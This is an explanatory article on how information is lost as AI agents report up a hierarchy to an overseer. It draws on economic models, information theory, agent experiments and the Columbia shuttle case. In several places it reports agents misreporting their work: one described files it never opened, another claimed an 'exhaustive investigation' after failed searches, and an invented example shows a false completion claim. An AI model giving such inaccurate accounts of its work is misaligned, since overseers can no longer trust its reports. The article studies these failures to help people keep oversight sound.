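# Information Loss When AI Agents Report Up a Hierarchy

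## How layered AI agents report, and what can go missing

When a task is too large for one AI agent, developers split it among many agents in a reporting hierarchy. Worker agents at the bottom read the material or do the job. Manager agents assign the work and condense the workers' reports into a shorter report for the level above. At the top is an overseer, either the person who must judge the work or an agent acting for that person, who reads only the last and shortest report. Companies, armies and government departments have long used the same structure, which has a familiar weakness. A fact known at the bottom may be altered on the way up or never reach the person who needs it. Researchers have begun to measure how this happens among AI agents, which kinds of information are lost first, and whether anyone higher up notices.

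### Why agents work in layers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or open a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final message instead of a request. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

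All of that text has to fit into the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a working memory. The window holds everything the model can draw on while it writes, including instructions, documents, tool results, its own intermediate reasoning and the text it is writing. Its size is measured in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of 1 million tokens. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's interface rejects a request if the input alone is longer than the window.

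As a model is given more text, it recalls any one part less accurately, and this starts well before its context window is full. Engineers call the effect context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the design of these models, which relate every token to every other, so ten times the text means a hundred times as many pairs of tokens. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others.

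In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a security scan that one of their own agents ran as a single long session. By the time the agent wrote the last part of its report, the evidence from the early phases had dropped out of its context window. The agent summarized findings that did not match that evidence and confidently described files it had never opened. No error message appeared. The researchers point out that an agent cannot tell material it has forgotten from material that never existed.

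They propose adding a layer of agents and calculate the benefit. In their example, a context window holds 200,000 tokens, standing instructions take up 12,000, and each phase of the work adds 28,000, so the window overflows during the seventh phase. If each phase instead has its own short-lived agent, which reads the 28,000 tokens and reports back 1,500, the main agent can keep the results of about 125 phases in view. That is about nineteen times as many, whereas doubling the window would only roughly double the number. The factor of nineteen is the compression ratio, which is the length of what an agent reads divided by the length of its report. The sizes are assumed, but the arithmetic is simple enough to trust.

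To keep this gain, the main agent must read only summaries, because the ratio drops back to one as soon as it reads the raw evidence. A manager agent is therefore useful because it does not read what its workers read, but this also means it cannot tell from their reports alone what they left out.

Layers also save time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that assigns searches to workers running in parallel, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The layered system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by splitting up the list, while a single agent that searched one company after another failed. The layered system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

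Anthropic now offers developers a tool for coordinating dozens to hundreds of agents in a single run. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that work on the problem took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

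### One reporting cycle

The manager first assigns a task to a worker agent, which Anthropic calls a "subagent". The worker normally starts with an empty conversation and receives only the text of the assignment, so it does not know anything the manager knows but leaves out. Anthropic found that a good assignment needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Its early lead agents wrote assignments like "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Information can therefore go missing before anyone writes a report, because no worker was assigned to look for it.

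Next the worker reads and acts, and it may open dozens of files and run many searches. The requests and their results stay in the worker's own window. Anthropic's software also stores them in a separate file. This log of what an agent did is called its record.

The worker then writes its report, and only this final message goes to the manager. According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. The software adds a little information about how the work went. For example, if a worker stops because it has reached its turn limit, the software marks the output as partial. It adds no such mark when a file fails to open, but the manager learns of the failure if the worker mentions it.

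The manager merges the workers' reports. If it decides that something is missing, it may send out more workers. Otherwise it writes its own report. Anthropic tells developers that the manager may summarize a worker's findings in that report, so anyone who wants them word for word has to ask for that. Since workers can start their own workers, this merging can repeat at several levels. OpenAI used a similar step between groups of agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, where its coding agent Codex condensed each group's most useful insights to guide other groups.

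At the end of the cycle the overseer reads the top agent's report and decides something.

How a report is condensed depends heavily on the developers' instructions. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) print one such instruction in full in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*. Their supervising agent watches over other agents and, among other jobs, shortens long worker reports before the manager reads them. The instruction tells the model it is an "expert Intelligence Analyst working for a manager agent" and gives it the manager's request, the overall goal and the worker's full report. The model must turn the request into a checklist, search the whole report for each item, and combine what it finds into one "clean" answer. It must keep headings and lists, and answer fully enough that the manager need not ask a follow-up question. This answer then replaces the worker's report.

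The instruction doesn't require the worker to report its doubts, steps that failed or material it could not read. A checklist made from the manager's request includes these only if the manager thought to ask for them. Lin and colleagues were more cautious with raw web pages and files, where they tell the model to keep anything that could be useful for any task and to treat losing a key fact as worse than compressing too little. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is also more careful when it summarizes its own history to free up room, because it keeps unresolved bugs.

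Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their supervisor may omit or invent critical details when a single text runs to more than 200,000 characters. They think the token savings are worth that risk, and on their main test they were. The agents answered 50.91% of questions correctly with or without the supervisor, but used 29.68% fewer tokens with it. However, each of those questions has one definite answer, so the supervisor can work out what to keep. Many real tasks, like the next example, don't have one.

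### An invented example: 500 contracts

Suppose, in an invented example with invented numbers, that an overseer wants to know whether a set of 500 contracts contains anything worrying. Each contract is 10,000 tokens long, totaling 5 million tokens, about five times what the largest context windows above can hold. One top agent therefore directs 5 managers, who each direct 5 workers, for a total of 25 workers. Each report, at every level, is 1,000 tokens long.

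| Agent | What it reads | What it writes | Compression ratio | Average room per contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | 20 contracts, 200,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 200 to 1 | 50 tokens |
| Manager | 5 reports, 5,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5 to 1 | 10 tokens |
| Top agent | 5 reports, 5,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5 to 1 | 2 tokens |

The top agent receives 5,000 tokens summarizing 5 million tokens of contracts, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The compression ratios at each level multiply, and losses can too. The top agent's report to the overseer compresses the material by another factor of five.

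Contract 212 goes to worker 11. The worker reports that clause 14 may allow termination at 30 days' notice and that it could not open the annex. The worker's manager reads this along with four other reports and writes "minor termination risk". The top agent reads that and writes "no major issues".

The length limit did not force this outcome. The worker's remark takes up perhaps 25 tokens, and the manager's limit was 1,000. Both the manager and the top agent could have copied the remark in full and given less room to contracts with no findings.

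The annex disappears between the worker and the manager. This is an omission, meaning that something relevant was known lower in the hierarchy but is missing from the report. The contract number, the clause and the 30 days disappear at the same hop (the passage of information from one agent to the next).

The word "minor" is a distortion, meaning something reported in changed form. Worker 11 had said what the clause "may" allow, using a hedge, a word that shows how sure the writer is. It had not said how large the risk was. The manager added that rating without having seen the contract. "No major issues" distorts the report further. The phrase is logically consistent with one minor risk, but an overseer will read it as an all-clear for 500 contracts, one of which has an annex that no agent has read.

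Lin and colleagues print a log that shows a real distortion. The task was to identify the brand of some dog harnesses in a photograph and then find a story on that brand's website. The agents took the brand to be RC Pets, and none of their logged outputs presents this as a guess. They searched for the story three times and found nothing. The final answer referred to "an exhaustive investigation across all available RC Pets channels". When the supervisor was running, the agents identified the brand as Ruffwear and found the story.

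A false completion claim is a report that work was done when the record shows it was not. The contract example would contain one if the top agent had added, "All 500 contracts and their annexes reviewed." Worker 11's record shows a failed attempt to open the annex, which would prove the sentence false. Yet the top agent might have written it in good faith, since no report it read mentioned a failure. A worker can also misreport its own work, as the agent in the security scan did when it described files it had never opened. A checker can catch the missing clause or the word "minor" by reading the contracts alone, but needs the record to tell whether anyone opened the annex.

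### Loss on purpose

The top agent's summary is meant to leave things out, since nobody wants to read 5 million tokens. In *Context Cartography*, Wu and Gartner (2026) compare a summary to a map. They argue that shrinking a large territory onto a small surface always distorts something, so the mapmaker must choose which distortions are acceptable.

A high compression ratio therefore does not prove harm. In the successful search for the harness story, the supervisor cut a worker's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, a ratio of 33 to 1. The question was which meat the story mentioned, and the short version kept everything the asker needed: the answer (bacon), the passage it came from, the address of the page, and a note that searches for eight other words, including chicken and beef, had found nothing.

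An omission from a summary matters when the decision depends on the missing information. Suppose the overseer is thinking of buying the company that holds the 500 contracts, and contract 212 is with its largest customer. That customer's right to leave at 30 days' notice might change the price or end the deal. But if the overseer only wanted to know how many of the contracts are in euros, and the report gave the right number, leaving out clause 14 would do no damage.

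This judgement requires two pieces of information that sit at opposite ends of the hierarchy. Worker 11 has read the clause but is told about the purchase only if somebody wrote it into the assignment, while the top agent may have been told about the purchase but has never read the clause. Wu and Gartner describe how one agent's summary leaves out distinctions that the next agent requires, so the next agent receives well-formed text with a distorted meaning. Passing the purpose down with the task helps, and Lin and colleagues give their condensing model the overall goal. But this cannot help with everything because, as Anthropic warns, the importance of some details becomes apparent only later.

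Whether those details can be recovered depends on whether the original survives. Wu and Gartner distinguish summaries whose source is kept from summaries that permanently replace it. In the contract example, the files and the worker's record still exist, so anyone could go back to clause 14, but an overseer who has read "no major issues" has little reason to look.

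## How loss adds up from level to level

The warning about contract 212 became an all-clear after passing through three agents. Estimating how much a taller hierarchy would lose requires a rule for combining the losses at each level. Economists proposed such a rule in the 1960s, and researchers who study AI agents now use a similar one from information theory.

### Why a relay cannot add information

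Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any contract in a set is dangerous. Call the true answer Y. A worker reads the contracts, C, and writes a report, M, and the manager sees only M. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

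*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) shows that the best decision from the contracts is at least as good as the best decision from the worker's report. Anyone who has the contracts could write the same report, decide as the manager would, and be wrong just as often. They might also find a better method that uses the contracts directly. The same argument applies at every later hop.

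The theorem assumes that no new evidence enters along the way. A manager who opens contract 212 and reads clause 14 can learn things the report left out. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues point out in *Who Remembers What?* (2025) that mutual information cannot rise along a chain but can stay the same. A hop loses nothing, for example, when an agent copies a report word for word.

Acharjee and colleagues also define compound information loss as 1 − R_n, where R_n, the retention after n steps, is the mutual information between the original text and the nth version. This only makes sense if 1 stands for all the information in the original, because a long text contains far more than one bit. Mutual information is also hard to calculate for ordinary prose. For their 700 chains of summaries, the researchers instead scored each version on how similar in meaning it was to the one before and whether the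 original text supported it.

### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not keep growing forever. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, blamed the losses that build up as information and orders pass between levels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model, which has three main quantities:

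- s is the span of control, the number of subordinates under each manager.
- α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, a number between 0 and 1.
- n is the number of levels.

With one person at the top and s people under each manager, the bottom level has s^(n−1) workers. An order from the top crosses n−1 gaps between levels, so a fraction α^(n−1) of it reaches them. The firm's effective output is proportional to the product of the two, (αs)^(n−1).

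Williamson's α covers communication in both directions. Facts become garbled on the way up, which makes the orders worse, and the orders become garbled on the way down. Williamson argued that this would happen even if everyone in the firm had the same goals. To apply the model to reports alone, one can treat α as the share of relevant content that survives each step up the hierarchy.

The contract example has three levels of agents and a span of five. If 90% of the information survives each hop, 81% reaches the top agent, so the 25 workers are as useful as about 20 whose findings all got through. A hierarchy with seven levels and the same span would have 15,625 workers, but only 53% of the information would reach the top. The table uses invented values of α to show how quickly the results diverge.

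| Share surviving each hop (α) | Share reaching the top, 3 levels | Effective workers out of 25 | Share reaching the top, 7 levels | Effective workers out of 15,625 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90% | 22.6 | 74% | 11,486 |
| 90% | 81% | 20.3 | 53% | 8,304 |
| 80% | 64% | 16.0 | 26% | 4,096 |
| 50% | 25% | 6.3 | 1.6% | 244 |

Total output still rises with every level in the table, because each new level multiplies the number of workers by five and cuts output per worker by at most half. In Williamson's model, costs limit growth. The wage bill per worker, including a share of the managers' wages, stays the same however many levels the firm has, while what each worker earns for the firm shrinks in proportion to α^(n−1). With enough levels, a worker no longer earns enough to cover that wage bill, and adding levels stops raising profit before that point. AI agents use computing power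 instead of drawing wages, but the trade-off is similar.

A firm can remove levels by giving each manager more subordinates, but then each manager has less time for each subordinate. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn compare two ways to run 100 workers. With ten subordinates per manager, the firm needs three levels, and with five it needs four. If the flatter firm keeps 90% of the information at each hop between levels, it keeps 81% overall. The taller firm has one more hop, so it must keep more than 93% at each to retain more overall.

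In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the political economist Anthony Downs (1964) similarly proposed that distortions in government departments tend to accumulate as the number of levels rises. Officials at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs offered this as a hypothesis and gave no rate of loss. The last row of the table shows that a plausible-sounding rate would cause severe loss. If six officials in a row each pass on half of what they receive, only one part in 64 reaches the top.

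### A ceiling on what a team can do

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the data-processing inequality from a single chain to any network of agents in which messages only travel forward. Some evidence, such as the user's request, is available to every agent, while other evidence, such as a search result, enters at one agent. The agents pass messages along, and the last one acts. The paper proves that, on average, the network cannot do better than a central decision maker who sees all the evidence and uses it as well as possible.

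This central decision maker is an ideal, because no real agent uses everything it reads perfectly. The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on how well a team can perform, but a real single agent may also fall well short of that limit.

A stronger result holds when all the agents work from the same evidence, as when a planner, a critic and a reviewer share one set of documents. However developers arrange the agents, the outcome can be no better than with a single well-chosen summary under the same size limit as the final message. Having a reviewer only reread that message cannot improve on this bound, though running a test or consulting an outside source can.

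Ao and colleagues also measure how far a network falls below the ceiling. They compare two sets of probabilities for the possible answers: those an ideal reader would assign after seeing all the evidence, and those it would assign after seeing only the final message. The average difference between them is the cost of communication. How to measure the difference depends on how one scores predictions. Under the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the probabilities. Under logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to what turns out to be true, the cost is

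I(Y; H | M)

where H is the full evidence. This is the information about the answer that the evidence could still give someone who has already read the message. In a chain of reports, the total cost is the sum of the costs at each hop.

The researchers then tested relays of agents on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 90.7% right. Relays of two, three and five agents got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%. Random guessing would get about 25%.

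These figures overstate what an ordinary hierarchy would lose. Only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent relay it was told to analyze the question without answering it. A manager normally knows the question it is trying to answer. The agents probably also misused some of the information they received, because lost information alone cannot explain a score below chance. An ideal reader with a useless message could still score at chance by guessing.

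The format of the messages mattered too. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay got 58.1% right when it passed prose and 75.2% when it passed four probabilities, one for each option. However, the probabilities showed the later agents the first agent's answer, which the instructions for the prose relay had forbidden.

Ao and colleagues also tested the value of new evidence by asking an agent about 200 fictional entities, which it could not have learned about in training. It got 24.3% right on its own and 82.7% when it could look the entities up. Worker agents that open files nobody else has read also add new evidence, so a hierarchy can have more evidence than any of its members. The theorem limits what the hierarchy can do with that evidence afterwards.

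### How a signal fades over several relays

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives a formula for the simplest kind of report, a single yes or no. Signal strength is defined as twice the accuracy minus one, so 0 is pure guessing and 1 is always right. Each relay multiplies the strength by a factor γ. If a relay reverses the message with probability ε, then γ = 1 − 2ε. After L identical relays, the strength is γ^L times its original value.

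Suppose a worker's verdict is right 95% of the time, so its strength is 0.9, and each relay reverses one message in ten, so γ is 0.8. The verdict is right 86% of the time after one relay, 79% after two, and 62% after six.

The same example shows how this formula fits with the measure that Ao and colleagues use. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the worker's verdict contains 0.71 bits of information about the answer. After one relay 0.42 bits remain, and after two 0.25. The first relay loses 0.30 bits and the second 0.16, for a total of 0.46. Each relay multiplies the strength by a fraction, whereas the lost bits add up, but both describe the same decline.

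A manager with several subordinates may be able to reverse this decline. Suppose three workers judge the same contract independently and each is right 70% of the time. If every report arrives intact, a manager who takes the majority view is right 78% of the time. If γ is 0.8, the manager is right 73% of the time, which is still better than a single worker. If γ is 0.5, that falls to 65%, which is worse. Liu and colleagues prove that tall hierarchies of this kind have a sharp threshold for γ, above which weak signals grow stronger from level to level and below which they weaken until reports are no better than chance. With three independent workers under each manager, the threshold is two-thirds.

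The threshold is higher when workers make the same mistakes, as Liu and colleagues expect agents with the same model and instructions to do. They tested the theory in simulations, not with language models. Majority voting would not have preserved the warning about contract 212, because only one worker read that contract.

Liu and colleagues argue that intermediate levels are worth having only when a single agent cannot read all the reports. An agent can read at most W/m reports, where W is the size of its context window and m is the length of each report. In the contract example, the 25 workers' reports total 25,000 tokens, and a million-token window could hold forty times as much, so the top agent could have read them all directly. The five managers were of little help to it, and the warning lost its details at the hop they added.

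### Accurate reports that tell the manager nothing

In the cases so far, someone garbled information or left it out, but information can also be lost when every report is accurate. Suppose a machine has two settings, each equally likely to be on or off, and a fault occurs if exactly one is on. One worker sees setting A and another sees setting B. The manager asks each worker how likely a fault is.

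| Setting A | Setting B | Fault | First worker's report | Second worker's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | No | 50% | 50% |
| Off | On | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| On | Off | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| On | On | No | 50% | 50% |

Whatever setting one worker sees, the other is equally likely to match it or not, so each worker's correct report is always 50%. The manager receives two honest, perfectly calibrated reports and knows no more than before. If the workers had reported "on" or "off", which takes one bit each, the manager would have known the answer for certain.

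*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies this problem with a similar example, in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one was delivered. The paper defines the reporting loss as the extra prediction error an ideal reader makes when it gets each agent's exact probability instead of the underlying evidence. In the example of the two settings, the reporting loss is one bit. The loss is zero when the agents' observations are independent of each other once the answer is known, as can be true of three sensors that separately measure whether a machine is broken. A manager can then combine their probabilities without losing anything, as long as it doesn't count any shared information twice.

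In November 2026, Chu and Shen published experiments that separate this unavoidable loss from mistakes the agents make. They mainly used two small open Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. In one task, one agent knew a customer's requirements and another knew a product's specifications. When the agents reported only their probabilities of a match, combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, the final agent got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so better-calibrated agents would not have closed the gap. In a separate test with nine settings, the calculated reporting loss predicted the larger model's actual penalty to within 0.03 bits.

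Other experiments tested whether agents choose the right evidence to send. One agent held a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry mattered. When messages were limited to 64 tokens and the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct. All 100 were correct when the second agent first said which entry it needed. Asking first had no advantage when a more compact code let the whole manual fit into the message. Asking also failed when an agent left out the crucial question, as a model from Google's Gemma family did in 32 of 50 exchanges.

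An agent can also receive everything it needs and still get the answer wrong. The larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it was given a complete coded manual of 1,024 entries. It answered all 25 correctly when it was given only the relevant entry, or when it had the full manual and a reasoning limit eight times as high.

These are small artificial tasks in which the researchers know exactly which facts matter, but they show that different failures need different remedies. More reasoning helped the agent that struggled with the long manual, but no amount of it would help a manager who has only two reports of 50%.

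### Where the simple formulas fail

In real organizations, the fraction of information lost varies widely from hop to hop, although Williamson's basic formula assumes it is constant. *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups* (1980) describes a test of 13 army command groups that had to pass on information from a briefing. Between 17% and 80% of the required information got through, depending on the channel. If a report had to pass through both the worst and the best of these channels, about 14% would survive, and making the best channel perfect would raise this only to 17%. A designer should therefore look for the worst hop before trying to improve the average one.

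Losses at different hops can also affect each other. In the same test, battalion commanders who passed on more information received less from their staffs. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate another case, in which a poorly informed boss asks poor questions, gets less useful answers, and then asks even worse questions. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions and did not recover. But this result depends on how quickly answers are assumed to get worse as questions do. In an earlier version, answer quality fell only in proportion to question quality, and no collapse occurred.

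Dependence can also make losses smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose half the facts in a set of reports are so striking that every manager repeats them, and the other half are so dull that the first manager drops them all. The first hop loses 50% and later hops lose nothing, so half the facts remain after six hops. The formula predicts that only 1.6% would remain, which is one-half raised to the sixth power. The result of a long chain therefore depends on whether the same kinds of fact are at risk at each hop, as well as on the loss rate measured at one hop.

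Economists have also disputed Williamson's conclusion. In *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Goubko and Mishin review later models in which α depends on how hard people work and how closely managers monitor them. In Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz's model, the firm's ability to grow depends on the details of the monitoring. In Yingyi Qian's model, profit keeps rising with size despite the loss of control. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the Calvo and Wellisz result because they consider its assumptions doubtful. Even so, α depends partly on design, so a developer can try to raise it.

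Finally, losing text does not always harm the decision. For the earlier question of how many contracts are in euros, each worker can report a count and each manager can add up five counts, so the total stays exact through any number of levels. Compound information loss would still be close to its maximum, because it compares each version with the whole original text. Ao and colleagues make the general point that a long chain does not harm the decision if the final message leads an ideal reader to the same probabilities as the full evidence.

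### One agent or a team

If every hop risks losing information, we might expect one agent working alone to beat a team. Tran and Kiela tested this with two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Using four models from 2025, they compared a single agent with five kinds of team and gave each side the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, a series of workers pass messages forward, and a final agent writes the answer. The table gives average accuracy across all the models and both sets of questions.

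| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams led at 100 tokens, a budget too small for much useful reasoning. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, and the best team had almost caught up at 10,000. The sequential team stayed about four percentage points behind, as expected if passing messages loses information.

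Some of its errors show this directly. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions in the harder set that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Single agents made the same mistake less often, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

A team can still outperform a single agent that makes poor use of a long text. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the full text contains at least as much information as the team's messages, but the agent may not find that information. If context rot causes the agent to miss half of what matters, short reports that keep two-thirds of it will be more useful.

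Tran and Kiela imitated this problem by damaging the text given to one of the Qwen models. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team did clearly better, and it also led when 70% of the tokens were masked. But the single agent kept a small lead when the tokens were deleted, and it stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. The team therefore did better only under certain kinds of severe damage, and random tokens are a rough substitute for the difficulty of reading a very long document.

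A single agent with a window of a million tokens would have to read the 500 contracts in batches and carry notes from one batch to the next. Those notes are reports too, and the agent would lose anything it left out of them unless it went back to the contracts.

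## Which kinds of information disappear first

A conclusion usually survives more levels of reporting than the evidence for it or the doubts about it, although the formulas for adding up losses treat every fact alike. In the contract example, worker 11's "may" and the mention of the unopened annex disappeared first, while the words "termination risk" lasted one level longer.

The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon named this pattern uncertainty absorption in their book *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient cannot judge how strong the evidence was and can only decide how far to trust the sender. Suppose one worker agent has read a whole contract and another has skipped an annex it could not open. If both write "no problems found", their manager cannot tell which check was complete.

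### How doubts about the space shuttle thinned out

The space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. According to NASA (2013), a piece of foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out what the engineers knew during the flight and what their superiors heard.

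Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage while Columbia was in orbit, and they wanted photographs of the wing. On January 21 their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, warned in an email that without better images the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Program managers turned the request down. The engineers considered including a slide on the need for photographs in their final briefing, but dropped the idea.

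At 7:00 a.m. on January 24, Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, heard the team's findings in a 40-minute briefing. The presenters stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit. They were using a computer model, Crater, far outside the range of its test data. They believed the foam was 640 times as large as the pieces in those tests, a figure that later analysis lowered to 400. They concluded that the analysis, limited as it was, did not show a danger to the flight. But one slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the difference in size appeared at the very bottom.

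An hour later McCormack gave senior managers a spoken summary of about three minutes, without the charts. He told them he was "just jumping to the conclusion of all that". He described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not mention how far the foam was outside its range. He did say there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, replied by restating the conclusion that there would be no burn-through and so no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody asked a technical question or requested the written analysis.

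At 8:59 a.m. someone in the evaluation room logged the "bottom line" that there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue. The official minutes of the meeting contained nothing about the foam.

The engineers' conclusion passed from the briefing to the meeting to the log almost unchanged. McCormack's summary left out the specific reason to distrust it, the mismatch between the foam and the model. His general remark about uncertainty reached the meeting but not the log. Since the conclusion was wrong, those doubts were the most valuable part of the briefing.

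Summarizing was only one cause. Managers had decided that the foam was a maintenance problem before the analysis began, and some engineers kept their concerns from senior managers. Still, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a general tendency for information to get "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises, until weak signals drop out of memos and presentations.

### A chain of 100 agents

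AI agents that have no superior to please lose similar kinds of information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a version of the telephone game, in which each player hears a message only from the player before. Every agent was a copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with no memory of earlier steps. It received the previous agent's text and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 agents each, all starting from the same text.

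That text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 items in it, including names, dates, figures, quotes and hedges. On average, 8.8 items (34%) survived to the end, and almost all the loss happened within the first 20 hops.

The table shows how many hops it took for half of each type of content to disappear.

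| Type of content | Example from the article | Hops until half was gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges and claims | The budget is "likely to increase" | 1 |
| Percentages, quotes and durations | 27% of residents oppose the plan | 1 to 3 |
| Vote counts, dates and people's names | The council voted 6–3 | 7 to 57 |
| Places, organizations, sums of money and quantities | Riverside, $4.7 million | 100 or more |

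Real hierarchies usually have only a few hops, so the start of the curve matters most. By these figures, an overseer three hops above the source would usually learn which city was involved, what the project cost and who was in charge, but most of the hedges and quotes would be gone. Half the hedges had disappeared after one hop, so even a hierarchy with one layer of managers would be affected.

The plateau occurred because the agents dropped the fragile items early and kept passing on the sturdy ones. If the rate of loss had been constant, less than 1% of the items would have remained after 100 hops.

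The article shrank from 195 words to about 50, although the instruction included no length limit. The agents mostly deleted details rather than replacing them. The final versions still scored about 0.78 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. Checking only that a report is on the same subject as its source would therefore miss the loss of two-thirds of the items.

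At the end of each chain, one more agent presented the information to a human reader. This did not bring lost facts back. The average went from 8.7 items to 8.8, which is unsurprising because the last agent had only the shortened text to work from.

These results come from one model, one article and one instruction, and the hedge category contained only two phrases. The agents also had to guess what was "important", because nobody told them what the information was for. A manager that knew its overseer was worried about cost overruns might have kept the warning that the budget was likely to rise. But each agent in the chain had only one short text to pass on, whereas a manager must fit several reports into one.

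### Reports drift toward the same level of confidence

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether losing hedges makes reports more confident, using ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious text called the link "speculative", and the boldest called weight loss a "biological certainty". They sent each text through 100 chains and scored how assertive the results were, from 0 for no confidence to 10 for absolute certainty.

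The cautious texts became more assertive and the bold ones became less so. Their scores began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended at around 4.4, with a gap of 0.6 between the highest and lowest averages. Texts that started out bold still scored slightly higher at the end, but the difference was too small for a reader to use.

Suppose one worker is almost certain that a contract is safe and another is only guessing. If both workers report their findings in the same moderately confident tone, the overseer cannot tell which one needs a second look. This is a different problem from exaggeration. Telling agents to sound less sure would not help, because it would lower the stated confidence in both findings without restoring the difference the overseer needs.

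The experiment does not show how quickly this would happen in a short hierarchy. The researchers published average changes after 100 hops, by which point the most cautious texts had gained less than two points. But a cautious text can lose an important hedge long before its overall tone changes much.

### Minority views and weaker arguments

Disagreement was also easily lost. In another test, the starting text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data: one stressed the benefits of wide access, another the risk of misuse, and the third the effect on public trust. After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained. All the texts initially acknowledged that each approach involved trade-offs, but only 59% still did at the end. Words that signal balance, such as "however", became 63% less common, with most of the decline in the first 20 hops.

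The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its key terms were still there, so a good paraphrase could have counted as a loss. But the texts also changed in form, from phrases like "one perspective emphasizes" to frameworks, principles and numbered lists. The agents turned a disagreement between people into a tidy description of a topic, without taking sides much more than before. If two workers disagree about a contract, an overseer would want to know that, and a list of "key considerations" does not show it.

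Ghafouri and Ferrara then looked at which arguments survive when a text contains several. They used four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. In each set, two arguments were strong, meaning that people readily think of them and find them persuasive, and two were valid but less obvious. For example, the environmental case for apartments requires the reader to follow several steps, from denser housing to less driving to lower emissions.

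The researchers listed eight key phrases for each argument. When agents passed on all four arguments together, strong arguments kept an average of two phrases (25%) and weak ones kept about one (14%). Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well, so the agents did not favor one political side.

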